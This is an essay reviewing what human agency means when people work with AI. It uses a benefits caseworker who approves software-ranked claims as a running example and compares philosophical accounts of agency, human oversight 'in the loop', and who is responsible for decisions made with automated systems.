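# Human agency in human-AI collaboration: what it is, what can reasonably be asked of it, and how to design for it

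## What human agency means and how AI systems shape decisions

Human agency is people's power to bring about or change outcomes by acting. In work that people share with artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually comes up when software does part of what a person used to do, such as sorting material, proposing an answer, or carrying out a step that the person then confirms. Philosophers, psychologists and interface designers all study human agency, using the term in different but overlapping senses. Anyone who assigns a person to approve or supervise an AI system relies on one of these senses, often without having chosen it.

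A caseworker in a benefits office might start her day with new applications that software has ranked overnight, each with a recommendation to grant or refuse. She opens the top file, reads a short summary and clicks "approve", and a letter goes out in her name. In one sense the decision is plainly hers, because nothing would have happened to the claim without her click. But the software put that file first, recommended the result and supplied the reasons, so she may have contributed only her consent. Whether the decision is hers depends on which of several related terms one has in mind.

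| Term | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A being or system with the capacity to act | The caseworker; people disagree about the software |
| Action | Something an agent does, typically on purpose and for a reason | Confirming a refusal |
| Agency | The power to bring about or change outcomes by acting | Whether a different choice by her would change who gets paid |
| Autonomy | In a person, self-government; in a machine, running without human intervention | Whether she may follow her own reading of the rules; how many claims the software settles alone |
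| Control | The means of making a process go as one intends | The buttons, permissions and time she has for altering a result |
| Oversight | Supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects | Checking a sample of decisions, with power to halt the software |
| Responsibility | Being the person whom others may properly ask to answer for an outcome | Her name on the letter |

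"Agency" and "autonomy" cause the most confusion. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, trace agency to the Latin *agere*, to set in motion or perform, and autonomy to the Greek words for self and law, so agency concerns performing and autonomy concerns governing oneself. Autonomy has a narrower meaning when applied to machines. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a machine's autonomy can reduce human control or oversight, as when a driverless car must avoid accidents faster than it could consult anyone.

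A person can easily have one of the things named in the table without another. Suppose the caseworker may overturn any recommendation, but her screen shows only a score. She has control without understanding, because she cannot tell when to change the result. A colleague might notice that the software has counted one month's wages twice, but find that the form has no field for correcting earnings. He understands the error but cannot fix it. If only a manager can reverse a refusal, but the letters carry the caseworker's name, she has responsibility without control. A supervisor who only watches a chart of weekly refusal rates is overseeing the software in a sense, but he does not change the outcome of any claim.

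### Acting intentionally, for reasons

The standard philosophical account of action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* divides the account into two claims. The first is that intentional action is the basic notion, and anything else a person does counts as an action because it derives from something she does intentionally. The second is that intentional action is closely connected with acting for a reason. Anscombe and Davidson's early view treated the two as identical and took a reason to consist of a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Many philosophers now think that intentions are more than combinations of desire and belief, but the connection with reasons has survived. The causal theory of action is separate from this account and adds that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the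 action in the right way.

The same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light may unknowingly alert a burglar. They do both, but only turning on the light is intentional. Similarly, the caseworker who confirms the refusal with the double-counted wages intentionally refuses a claim but unintentionally refuses an applicant who qualifies. A designer therefore has to ask under which description she acted intentionally, and what she would have needed to know to recognize that the other description also applied.

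The caseworker's reasons also need scrutiny. She might click to refuse a claim because the applicant earns too much, or because the system recommends refusal and she has forty files left. On the standard account of agency, she acts in both cases. Critics object that this account leaves out simpler kinds of agency, or the agent's own part in what she does. For the benefits office, its main limitation is that her reasons for acting can be unrelated to the claim.

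A stricter measure comes from research on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2023) had pairs of interior designers agree by chat on a chair for a room, producing 83 conversations. Annotators rated each designer's intentionality as strong if they stated a clear preference, moderate if they chose among options the other person offered, and absent if they merely accepted the other's preference. The caseworker who clicks through shows no intentionality on this scale, although Davidson would say that she acted intentionally. These judgments are compatible because the scale measures how much she influenced the result, while Davidson's account concerns whether she acted at all.

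Scores on the scale also correlated with how much influence the designers felt they had. Designers who said afterwards that they had determined a feature of the chair were more likely to have voiced a strong preference about it. When designers were dissatisfied with a feature, they more often reported low influence over it (42.7 per cent) than high influence (26.3 per cent). These are self-reports from conversations between two people of equal standing, so they are weak evidence about an employee dealing with her employer's software, but they suggest that agreeing to a decision feels different from making it.

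*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether AI assistants support their users' agency, uses the philosophical term "sourcehood" for this difference, meaning the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of her actions. It counts an assistant making a consequential choice for the user, such as whether to quit a job, as a possible loss of sourcehood. The caseworker is more the source of a refusal she reached by reading the file than of one she merely let through.

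### Acting through others and with others

Hardly anyone in an office acts alone, although the caseworker has been treated so far as if she did. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2018) takes much the same view as the philosophers, that an agent intentionally produces effects by acting, but he distinguishes three modes of agency. People exercise individual agency over what they can control personally. They exercise proxy agency when they get someone with more knowledge or greater means to secure a result they cannot bring about directly. They exercise collective agency when they pool their knowledge and skills and act together for a common purpose.

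All three occur in the benefits office. The applicant cannot pay himself, so he relies on proxy agency when he persuades an official to act for him. Two caseworkers and a medical adviser who work through a hard disability claim together exercise collective agency. Five people who each initial the same form in turn probably do not, because only the form connects their efforts. The software does not fit Bandura's definition of a proxy for the caseworker well, because she did not choose it, did not set its rules and cannot influence what it recommends. Those powers belong to her department, so if the software is anyone's proxy, it is the department's, as the caseworker is too.

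Bandura uses "proxy agency" for the agency people exercise when they get someone else to act for them. Sharma and colleagues describe it as acting on behalf of someone else, which mistakenly credits the agency to the helper. This mistake matters with AI because it treats a tool that serves a department's purposes as the party exercising agency. Bandura also describes how people excuse themselves for harm by displacing responsibility onto others or dispersing it so widely that no one bears it. People displace responsibility when they say "the system recommended it" and disperse it through a long chain of sign-offs.

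### Selecting, recommending, and acting subject to approval

Software can shape the caseworker's decision at three points. The least noticeable comes before she has decided anything, when the system selects which questions reach her and with which facts. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026), which is about students and tutoring software, includes in the decision the options on offer, the information that comes with them and the way the software presents the choice. In the benefits office, the summary determines which circumstances she weighs, and the ranking determines which claims she gets to before the day ends. She has no say over the claims she never opens, even if she judges the others entirely on their merits.

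A system may also recommend a decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, places such tools on a spectrum. At one end, decision-support tools offer recommendations or flag anomalies, and a clinician keeps the authority to interpret them. Semi-autonomous systems are further along, and staff may act on their outputs without mandatory review, typically because of workflow pressure. At the far end, staff treat the output as final. An office can move along this spectrum even if its software stays the same. If the number of claims doubles and the caseworker stops opening the files, the tool is no longer just supporting the caseworker's decisions.

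The system can also prepare an action, such as a letter, a payment or a refusal, and wait for the caseworker to approve it with a click. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this low autonomy, meaning that the agent pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defends such pauses as a deliberate choice in high-stakes work because they keep decision authority with people and help meet demands for accountability and audit. That is a fair defence, but it assumes that the caseworker considers the action before approving it. She would still have to compose the decision herself if the system only made a recommendation, but she can approve a finished action without doing that work.

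The caseworker's software does all of this at once, so an office that focuses only on the approval button will leave the ranking and the summary unchanged.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's role in such an arrangement in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an output and acts. A person in the loop decides each case, while a person on the loop watches the system and can override it. When people are off the loop, or out of it, no one can guide or override the system once it has started.

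Many of the careful definitions of human involvement come from debates about weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, an argument about the United States Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) uses "in the loop" for some degree of direct human involvement, "on the loop" for oversight of an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" for the absence of people. He cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". Medical writers have adopted these terms in a milder form. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes in-the-loop oversight as participatory and on-the-loop oversight as supervisory.

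The caseworker who must click on every claim is in the loop. If the software paid claims by itself while she watched a queue and could stop a payment, she would be on the loop. If the software sent letters overnight and the office learned of a mistake only when an applicant complained, everyone would be off the loop.

These labels describe a person's position but not what she knows or can do there. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military AI, adds two positions that partly fill this gap. Someone over the loop has strategic oversight but not detailed control, and may have less information to base an intervention on. Someone beside the loop works in partnership with the system, and both contribute to the result. Even with these additions, a caseworker with ten seconds and a score gets the same label as one with an hour and the whole file. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*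 holds that accountability stays with a clinician who reviews and endorses an output, and becomes unclear where no review takes place "by design or by default". If nobody has time to use an approval step, review is missing by default, even though an organisation chart will show a human in the loop.

### How loosely researchers use the word

Research on human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, does little to settle what "agency" and "autonomy" mean. Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers on human agency or autonomy from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 gave an explicit definition. Another 47 implied one through context, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. For example, one paper about a two-player game described agency as making decisions rather than executing the other player's orders, but then reported that the players who gave the orders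 wanted more agency in shooting monsters. The reviewers call both terms "umbrella constructs", broad labels that cover a surprising variety of things.

The distinctions the review used to sort the papers are more useful than that verdict. In 122 papers, agency involved execution, meaning a person's own part in carrying something out, and in 99 it involved decision, meaning making choices. Many papers covered both. The caseworker's click is certainly execution. The review also distinguishes the influence a person actually has (113 papers) from the influence they feel they have (79), and these can differ. In two of the papers, electrical stimulation of the muscles triggered a person's response before the person could make it. Participants felt more agency when the stimulation came slightly later, even though it still pre-empted them. An operator's report of feeling in control therefore doesn't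 show that she is in control. Real latitude also doesn't always benefit the person who has it. In one workplace the review describes, workers could schedule their own tasks and make their own decisions, but this also brought stress, added responsibility, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

A newer review that deals directly with AI has the same difficulty. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) examined 134 papers on people and AI making something together, such as a story, an image or a program. They first distinguish agency, the intentional initiation of action, from control, the means of carrying out an intention. But when they discuss how people and machines divide agency, they define it as decision-making authority. Their category of "passive" AI is also inconsistent, because it includes both systems that act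 only when a user invokes them and AI that subtly influences how people behave towards one another. The review excluded 95 papers that discussed agency or co-creation without detailing or evaluating a concrete interaction design, so it reflects how designers use the word "agency" more than how theorists defend it.

Other recent papers also differ in how they use the term "agency". For Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, agency refers to who is in control and responsible for making decisions, which combines three rows of the table above. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, and explains that autonomy is the only component of agency its experiments vary. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats agency and autonomy as separate dimensions. Limiting an AI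 agent's agency means restricting the data and systems it can access, while limiting its autonomy means reserving certain decisions for people.

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* offers the most practical remedy: it requires researchers to specify which decisions they mean and who has authority over them. Instead of writing "the caseworker retains agency", a researcher would have to make a claim that can be checked, such as "the caseworker can change the amount of any award before it is paid".

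"Reasonable human agency" has no settled definition either. As a workable first definition, a person has reasonable agency over a decision if they have enough understanding, time, power and freedom for others to fairly hold them accountable for it. Of two caseworkers with the same software and job title, one may have that much agency and the other far less. What must be true of a caseworker's knowledge, powers, workload and software interface before a decision can fairly be called hers, and how could someone outside the office tell?

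## Choosing a concept of agency: capacity, impact or relation

An outsider could judge the caseworker's role in three ways. She could ask whether the caseworker can understand a claim and decide it for reasons. She could treat the caseworker and the software as a unit, since they produce the refusals together. Or she could trace everyone and everything that made a difference to a particular refusal. Philosophers have built a concept of agency on each of these approaches, and *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* (Soltanzadeh, 2024) compares them. Soltanzadeh regards such concepts as tools that suit some purposes better than others, so he does not look for one true definition. He wants a concept that explains how people and machines interact and can support rules for technology.

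### Agency as a capacity

On the traditional view, an agent is anything with the right internal abilities, but theorists disagree about which abilities those are. Many require beliefs and intentions, which in practice limits agency to individual people. Others argue that states and corporations can deliberate, that bacteria pursue goals, or that some machines meet the conditions for agency. In all these theories, being an agent depends on what something could do, whether or not it ever does it, so a caseworker on holiday is as much an agent as one at her desk.

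Soltanzadeh finds this view behind the demand for human oversight in AI policy, including the European Commission's ethics guidelines, Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the United Nations' principles on AI. On this view, people can reason, understand context and weigh values, so having a person oversee a machine should help keep its operation lawful and morally acceptable. He concedes that the official documents leave their theory open to interpretation and that academic writers state the assumption more clearly.

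Lawyers have good reasons to think in terms of capacities. Courts look for intent when they assign criminal responsibility, and intent requires the capacity to form intentions. Human rights also need a basis that does not depend on how much a person has achieved. In James Griffin's theory, which Soltanzadeh cites with approval, a slave has the same rights as a feudal lord because both have the capacity for agency, although the lord affects far more of what happens.

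Soltanzadeh nevertheless thinks the view is a poor guide to work with machines, partly because the relevant abilities may belong to the person and the tool together. Someone who plans a route with a map, or reaches a diagnosis with an ultrasound scanner, does part of the thinking with the equipment. Soltanzadeh concludes that nobody can trace such a decision back to one person, although this may still be possible where person and machine function independently. His examples do not support so broad a conclusion, because a doctor who needs a scanner to see a tumour can still know what the image shows and how far to trust it. The examples do show that an employer cannot learn what a caseworker can do by interviewing her away from her screen. She may be able to spot double-counted wages with the whole file open, but not with only a summary.

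Working with a machine can also weaken a person's abilities. Soltanzadeh points to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself, and to skills that fade as people hand over tasks. A department may hire an experienced caseworker to catch the software's mistakes, and after two years of using the software she may no longer be able to. But this objection assumes that her abilities matter, since otherwise the department would lose nothing when they declined. It counts against treating agency as permanent, and it gives the department a reason to keep checking her abilities.

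The objection Soltanzadeh considers most fundamental is that an employer cannot take on only an operator's useful capacities. An operator who can stay alert and intervene sensibly can also become frightened, tired, biased or inattentive, and the employer has no guarantee that the operator will use good judgement. Soltanzadeh infers that any proposal based on capacities will face the same problem, and that smarter or faster software won't solve it.

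That inference is too strong. A rule that only requires a human in the loop does have this problem. But a department could also require that the person be trained, see the whole file, have twenty minutes for each claim and have a colleague take over when she tires. This rule still relies on human capacities, but it also sets the conditions in which people can use them.

### Agency in the combination of person and machine

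If some abilities belong to a person and a tool together, perhaps agency does too. In *Reassembling the social*, the sociologist Bruno Latour (2005) describes an agent as whatever makes some difference to a state of affairs. A professor in the book tells a student that tools are never mere tools, because "they always modify the goals you had in mind". The theorist Karen Barad locates agency in relationships and holds that things exist because of their interactions. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that agency arises from the association of humans and technology and is never purely one or the other.

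A designer who takes this seriously will expect software to change the job, including what the worker is trying to do. When a ranked queue replaces a stack of envelopes, a caseworker who set out to decide claims correctly may start trying to clear the top of the queue by five o'clock.

Soltanzadeh reads Latour, Verbeek and Barad as saying that when people and technology produce an outcome together, only the whole combination is an agent. This fits Verbeek and Barad better than Latour, who thinks individual objects can act too. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, quote him complaining that if only humans with intentions can act, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a door closer could.

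Soltanzadeh first objects that the law needs individuals to hold responsible. Courts attribute wrongdoing to people who answer for what they did, and if a court found that "the caseworker and her software" had wrongly refused a claim, nobody would be liable. Corporations make this objection less conclusive. As Chai and Railton point out, a corporation can pursue goals that its members do not share, and the authorities can fine it or break it up as a unit. But a corporation has its own property and legal identity, which a caseworker and her software do not have as a pair.

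His other objection is that a combination has no natural boundary. He imagines a military operator using radar to detect incoming missiles. If only combinations act, the agent is the operator together with the radar. But they belong to a unit whose commander uses their data to intercept the missiles with an anti-missile system. The agent is then the whole unit, and nothing inside it counts as an agent, including the operator and radar. The unit belongs to an army, which may have allies, so an investigator who wanted to know why a missile got through would learn only that an alliance had acted. This objection is more damaging because it also affects people with no interest in liability, such as an engineer who needs to know which part to change.

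### Agency as impact

Soltanzadeh's own proposal still focuses on interaction, but it allows individual people and things to be agents. An agent is anything that has an impact that plays some role in the lives of the people who attribute agency. A small asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because the collision makes no difference to any human activity. An alien hermit who only contemplates his solitary existence is not an agent either, however intelligent he may be.

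Agency in this sense depends on context. An ultrasound scanner is not an agent in a diagnosis if the doctor disregards the scan and relies on blood tests, but it is an agent if the patient then sees a second doctor who relies on the same images. People's agency varies in the same way. A technician with ideas about responsible product development has more agency in a company that listens to him than in one that doesn't.

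The proposal avoids the boundary problem because it recognises agents at several levels at once. The radar influences what the operator perceives, and the operator and radar together influence what the commander believes. The commander decides to use the anti-missile system, and the whole unit shoots the missile down, which affects the tactics of other forces. All of these count as agents, so an investigator can choose the level that suits her question, or look further back, to the people who designed the radar.

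Agency also comes in degrees, because some agents influence an outcome more than others. Soltanzadeh describes a group of tourists planning their route with maps and advice from locals. If one member usually persuades the rest to follow his intuitions, he has more agency than they do. The tourists are easy to compare because they all contribute in the same way, by suggesting routes. In a hospital or an office, the contributions differ in kind, so Soltanzadeh sorts them into six "channels of impact". Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to remove a lump from a patient's thyroid and uses software to help read the scans.

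| Channel | What it covers | In the decision about the lump |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Forming the intention that others carry out | The consultant decides that the lump should come out |
| Sensation | Gathering information | A sonographer and an ultrasound scanner produce images |
| Evaluation | Interpreting the information so that someone can act on it | Software rates the lump as probably cancerous, and a radiologist reviews the rating |
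| Action | Changing the state of affairs | A surgeon removes the lump |
| Design | Determining what the equipment can do and how people must work with it | The manufacturer chose the score at which the software flags a lump |
| Regulation | Setting norms, from workplace rules to binding law | The hospital requires a biopsy before surgery, and courts can hold its staff liable |

One person may contribute through several channels, as the consultant does if she also operates. The time people spend on a task is a poor guide to their influence, because a surgeon may need three hours to carry out what the consultant decided in five minutes. Regulation has little influence unless someone can identify wrongdoers and enforce the rules against them.

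People have traditionally considered goal setting the most influential channel. A commander who orders a soldier to shoot down an aircraft has more agency than the soldier or the weapon. Soltanzadeh argues that AI can upset this order. If the consultant simply follows the software's rating, she still formally decides on surgery, but the software has more influence on the outcome. Kong (2026), who studies people's sense of agency, makes the related point that generative AI can shape a person's autonomy while she is still forming a decision.

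An approval button therefore gives the consultant a part in goal setting, but it doesn't help if a rating has already determined the outcome. Soltanzadeh adds that people can exercise a high degree of agency through design and regulation even where technical systems dominate in use. That is true, but the people who design and regulate a system are usually not the people who use it. The manufacturer may exercise human agency by choosing a threshold, but that gives the consultant no influence over what happens to her patient.

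### Dice, omissions and responsibility

Soltanzadeh sets no conditions on what an agent is like inside, so he accepts that dice can be agents. If someone rolls a die to decide what to wear, the die influences what she does, and that is all he means by calling it an agent. He still thinks abilities matter, since a vacuum cleaner cannot recommend chess moves and so cannot influence anyone that way. But no single list of abilities determines what is an agent in every context.

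The dice example is only a small problem if "agent" just means "thing with influence", but then it is not clear that the word helps. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran takes a different view in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. He argues that current AI systems are not agents, because they do not actively maintain themselves as living things do, but that they can still profoundly change how people exercise and delegate their own agency. A hospital can therefore use Soltanzadeh's channels without deciding whether its software is an agent.

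Timaite and Castelle have a political reason for caution. They regard agency as a status that people attribute to others when holding them accountable. Companies may benefit from persuading the public that AI models are agents, because blame can then pass from the developer to the model. Soltanzadeh could reply that he does not infer responsibility from agency. He would find it harder to answer another objection, which Timaite and Castelle quote from the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, that agency is not a measurable quantity. Soltanzadeh's examples rank influences without measuring them, and it is hard to see how to compare a radiologist's influence with a manufacturer's. His "degrees" work best as a rough ranking within a single decision.

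Omissions are a bigger problem. Suppose the software rates a lump as harmless and a radiologist approves the rating without looking at the scan, although she would have recognized the tumour if she had looked. She contributed almost nothing to the outcome, so she seems to have had little agency in it, but she is the person most people would blame. Her failure to look could count as an impact because looking would have changed the outcome, but this brings back the capacity account, since it depends on what she was able to do.

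People can also have a large impact without understanding what they are doing. A clerk who mistypes a patient number might send the wrong person to surgery, but the size of that impact doesn't tell us how much the clerk is to blame. Soltanzadeh thinks his account can support the view that agents and bearers of responsibility are different classes, and says that the relation between the two needs further research. This is reasonable, but it weakens his complaint that relational accounts give the law no individuals to hold liable. His own account identifies individuals but doesn't yet explain which of them should be liable.

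### Knowing what one is doing

What Anscombe called "practical knowledge" might be missing. She thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without having to observe themselves. Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that AI can weaken this knowledge. In their example, a man is sketching a robot. If asked why he is moving his pencil, he can say that he is drawing a robot, and then explain why he wants to draw one. But if an AI tool generates the robot's arm and someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the AI rendered it. Watercolour is also unpredictable, but a painter can explain how the paint bled by referring to her technique.

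Showing people how the software works may not solve this. Zhang and Varshney use Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's distinction between inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. An inscrutable system is too complex for people to understand. A nonintuitive one may be fully transparent, but its outputs don't correspond to reasons that people find meaningful. A caseworker might learn that a claim scored badly because the applicant submitted it at night, and still not understand why that would be a reason to refuse it.

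How opaque a system is depends partly on who is using it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. The same software can therefore be more opaque to a caseworker than to its developer. Training the caseworker may help, but only up to a point. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in principle, so even their developers may be unable to understand core aspects of how they work.

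One objection is that human minds are also often opaque to one another, and sometimes to themselves, as the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes. Chai and Railton agree, and add that researchers can probe neural networks in ways that they cannot probe people. They conclude that people can have a reasonably safe social life without full transparency.

Zhang and Varshney can reply that people are able to defer to one another. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's whole plan, but he knows that the captain does, and he can explain his work as part of the crew's effort to reach harbour. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it has no consciousness and cannot genuinely give reasons.

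The appeal to consciousness may be unnecessary. The caseworker needs someone who can explain the refusal, and that can be a person behind the software. If the software applies an earnings limit, she can defer to the policy officer who knows why the limit exists. But if it produces a score that nobody can explain, she has no one to defer to, whether or not machines can be conscious.

The argument also doesn't show that she acts unintentionally. She has practical knowledge that she is following a recommendation, even if she has no practical knowledge that she is refusing a person who earns too much.

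This loss may matter even if the software's decisions are good. Vredenburgh's *Freedom at Work* argues that explanations of algorithmic decisions are valuable in themselves, because people rely on them to work out their attitude to the institutions that shape their lives. But the loss is not inevitable. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* argues that scientists can use AI to improve their practical understanding when it helps them build their own skills. Zhang and Varshney suggest that people should learn every step of a process before automating it, although they acknowledge that their design proposals still need empirical testing.

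### Capacities that come in degrees

Practical knowledge is itself a capacity, so Anscombe's argument leads back to the kind of account that Soltanzadeh rejects. But a capacity account does not have to divide the world into agents and everything else. Chai and Railton, in the 2026 update of their paper, describe agency in terms of seven capacities:

- representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
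- having goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
- learning when outcomes differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less independently

Each capacity comes in degrees, so every agent has a profile of capacities rather than a single score. A sponge larva has these capacities only to a low degree, but it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a profile. A grain of sand in the current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva, because nothing inside it organises its movement around a task. More sophisticated agents can also reflect on themselves and regulate their behaviour by norms.

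This gives different results from Soltanzadeh's account. A die has none of the seven capacities, even when a lot depends on the roll. A larva on a reef that nobody visits has several of them but no impact on human life.

Chai and Railton use profiles to describe systems, but the same list can reveal what is wrong with a job. The caseworker who clicks through her files knows only what is in the summary of each claim. She doesn't compare alternatives, and if nobody tells her which refusals were mistaken, she can't learn from them. She may be strong in all seven capacities, but her job barely uses them. Profiles therefore help with Soltanzadeh's objection that people don't always exercise the capacities they have, because a designer can ask which capacities the role requires.

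Profiles can also explain why people sometimes overlook a system's influence. Crook roughly assesses a video recommender on eight similar dimensions in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*. The recommender is highly goal-directed and fairly good at learning, but it has essentially no body and cannot reflect on its goals. Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by features such as a body and self-propelled movement, so they may not notice that the recommender is pursuing a goal that conflicts with their own. Similarly, in the benefits office, if the vendor trained the ranking to maximise the number of files closed each day, the caseworker might not notice pressure that she would resist from a colleague.

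### Which concept for which question

The choice of concept depends on what someone wants to find out. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) wants a theory of agency to help people decide what to build and whether to accept what has already happened. In Facal's report, the ethicist Dominic Martin similarly advises people to start with the normative question at stake, such as responsibility or governance, before turning to metaphysics.

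A department designing the caseworker's role needs to know who and what influences a refusal, and the impact account is best suited to this. It draws attention to the ranking, the summary and the earnings calculation, which may all influence the refusal more than her click does. Relational accounts are useful for noticing how the software changes her goals and way of working, but less useful for deciding which part of the arrangement to fix.

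A tribunal judging the caseworker after a wrongful refusal needs to know what she was able to understand and do at the time, which is a question about capacity. It is still a valid question despite Soltanzadeh's objections, but because of them the tribunal should consider what she could do with the equipment she had, given how long she had worked with it and the state her workload had left her in.

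Reasonable agency over a decision requires both power and understanding. The impact account can help to trace power, but only a capacity account can assess understanding, so both concepts are needed. The caseworker who cannot see the double-counted wages lacks understanding, and the colleague who sees them but cannot correct them lacks power. Using both concepts still leaves open whether the refusal was the caseworker's action, the department's, or something they did together.

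## Deciding whose action it is and who answers for it

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) compares how two companies responded to crashes involving their cars. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". A department that has wrongly refused a claim could follow Google and treat the refusal as its own action, or follow Tesla and treat it as the caseworker's.

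Engineers often describe people and AI systems as teammates, which suggests that she and the software refused the claim together. Philosophers disagree about whether a person and a machine can do anything together in the full sense, and about whether the answer matters for deciding whom to blame.

### What it takes to act together

Two friends may be taking a walk together, while two strangers moving in exactly the same way are only walking side by side. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) reviews the main explanations of this difference. Philosophers agree that people who act together have a shared intention, so each of them intends that *they* do something. The explanations differ on what a shared intention consists of.

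On Michael Bratman's account, two caseworkers called Anna and Ben share an intention to settle a disability claim if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they settle the claim, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through sub-plans that mesh, meaning that both can carry out their plans successfully.
3. Both conditions are common knowledge between them.

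If Anna plans to phone the doctor on Tuesday and Ben plans to send the decision on Monday, their sub-plans don't mesh, and one has to change.

Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together also requires commitments that oblige each person to do their part and entitle the other to expect it. If Ben goes home halfway through, he disappoints Anna and also fails to give her the help he owed her. John Searle holds that each person must have a "we-intention", a biological phenomenon that does not reduce to ordinary individual intentions.

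Only moral agents can have obligations, so AI systems fail Gilbert's test if they are not moral agents, as most writers on the subject assume. They fail Searle's test because they are not biological. They are more likely to meet Bratman's conditions, because a machine could in principle have a state that works as an intention. But Köhler points out that most AI systems don't need to intend anything jointly to be useful. The benefits software can rank claims overnight without any state about what it and the caseworker will do together.

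Some newer systems come closer. An AI agent that proposes a plan, lets the user change it and adjusts its remaining steps to fit has something like meshing sub-plans. It is harder to show that the agent intends for the two of them to finish the work together, since it may only be following the user's instructions.

### Partner or instrument

Nyholm nevertheless argues that people collaborate with machines such as self-driving cars. He classifies agents by what they can do, and his argument runs as follows:

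1. A self-driving car pursues goals on the basis of representations of its surroundings. It also follows traffic rules, and someone can stop it or take over. It therefore has "supervised and deferential" agency.
2. It does not have responsible agency, because it cannot understand criticism or defend its actions in reply.
3. Supervised agency is individual if the agent acts on its own initiative, and collaborative if it serves a goal that its supervisor set. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. A child who rakes leaves because the parent asked is collaborating, even if the child does all the raking.
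4. Travellers choose the car's destination, and designers and lawmakers determine its approach to safety. Its agency is therefore collaborative.
5. In a collaboration between a responsible agent and one that is not responsible, the responsible agent answers for the result. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, people blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun.

Some human is therefore responsible for what the car does. If a driver actively supervises the car and would take over when necessary, Nyholm holds the driver responsible, as Tesla did. If engineers monitor the car and keep updating it to drive as they think it should, he holds them mainly responsible.

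He leaves open the case of a car that a customer owns but the manufacturer keeps updating. He suggests asking who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. In the benefits office, the answer differs from one question to the next. The caseworker can stop a letter, but the software follows the department's preferences, and perhaps only the vendor understands it.

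Köhler accepts that the car has supervised agency but denies that this makes it a collaborator. The driver may intend to use the car to get home, while the car's only goal is to reach an address. The car works just as well if neither intends that they drive home together. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to hierarchical groups, in which one member has authority and the others intend to adopt that member's orders as their sub-plans, but even these groups need the shared intention.

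Köhler thinks that people use AI systems as instruments, much as they use trained animals. A police dog also has goals and acts under supervision, yet nobody has trouble assigning responsibility when it bites a bystander. Its trainers should have prepared it for the job and warned its handlers of the risks. Its handlers must not send it where the risk of harm is too high. Designers have far more control over an AI system than trainers have over a dog, so Köhler holds them to stricter norms. He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine if each has a five per cent chance of harming a bystander.

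Köhler has the better explanation. Nyholm's examples show that someone who starts and supervises an activity can be responsible for it, but that responsibility doesn't require joint action. Köhler can even explain the bank robbery, since the adult uses the child as an instrument. On his account, a tribunal can also find several people at fault, or none, without first identifying a senior partner. Nyholm's questions are still useful, because the answers help establish what each person had a duty to do.

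The comparison with animals applies less well to office work, because a dog handler normally gets to know the dog. The caseworker is more like a guard whose employer gives him a half-trained dog and orders him to patrol with it. The guard is responsible for how he handles it, but his employer is responsible for the decision to send it out. On this view, the department is the main user of the benefits software, and the caseworker is responsible only for her part in using it.

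### Extended persons, group agents and co-agency

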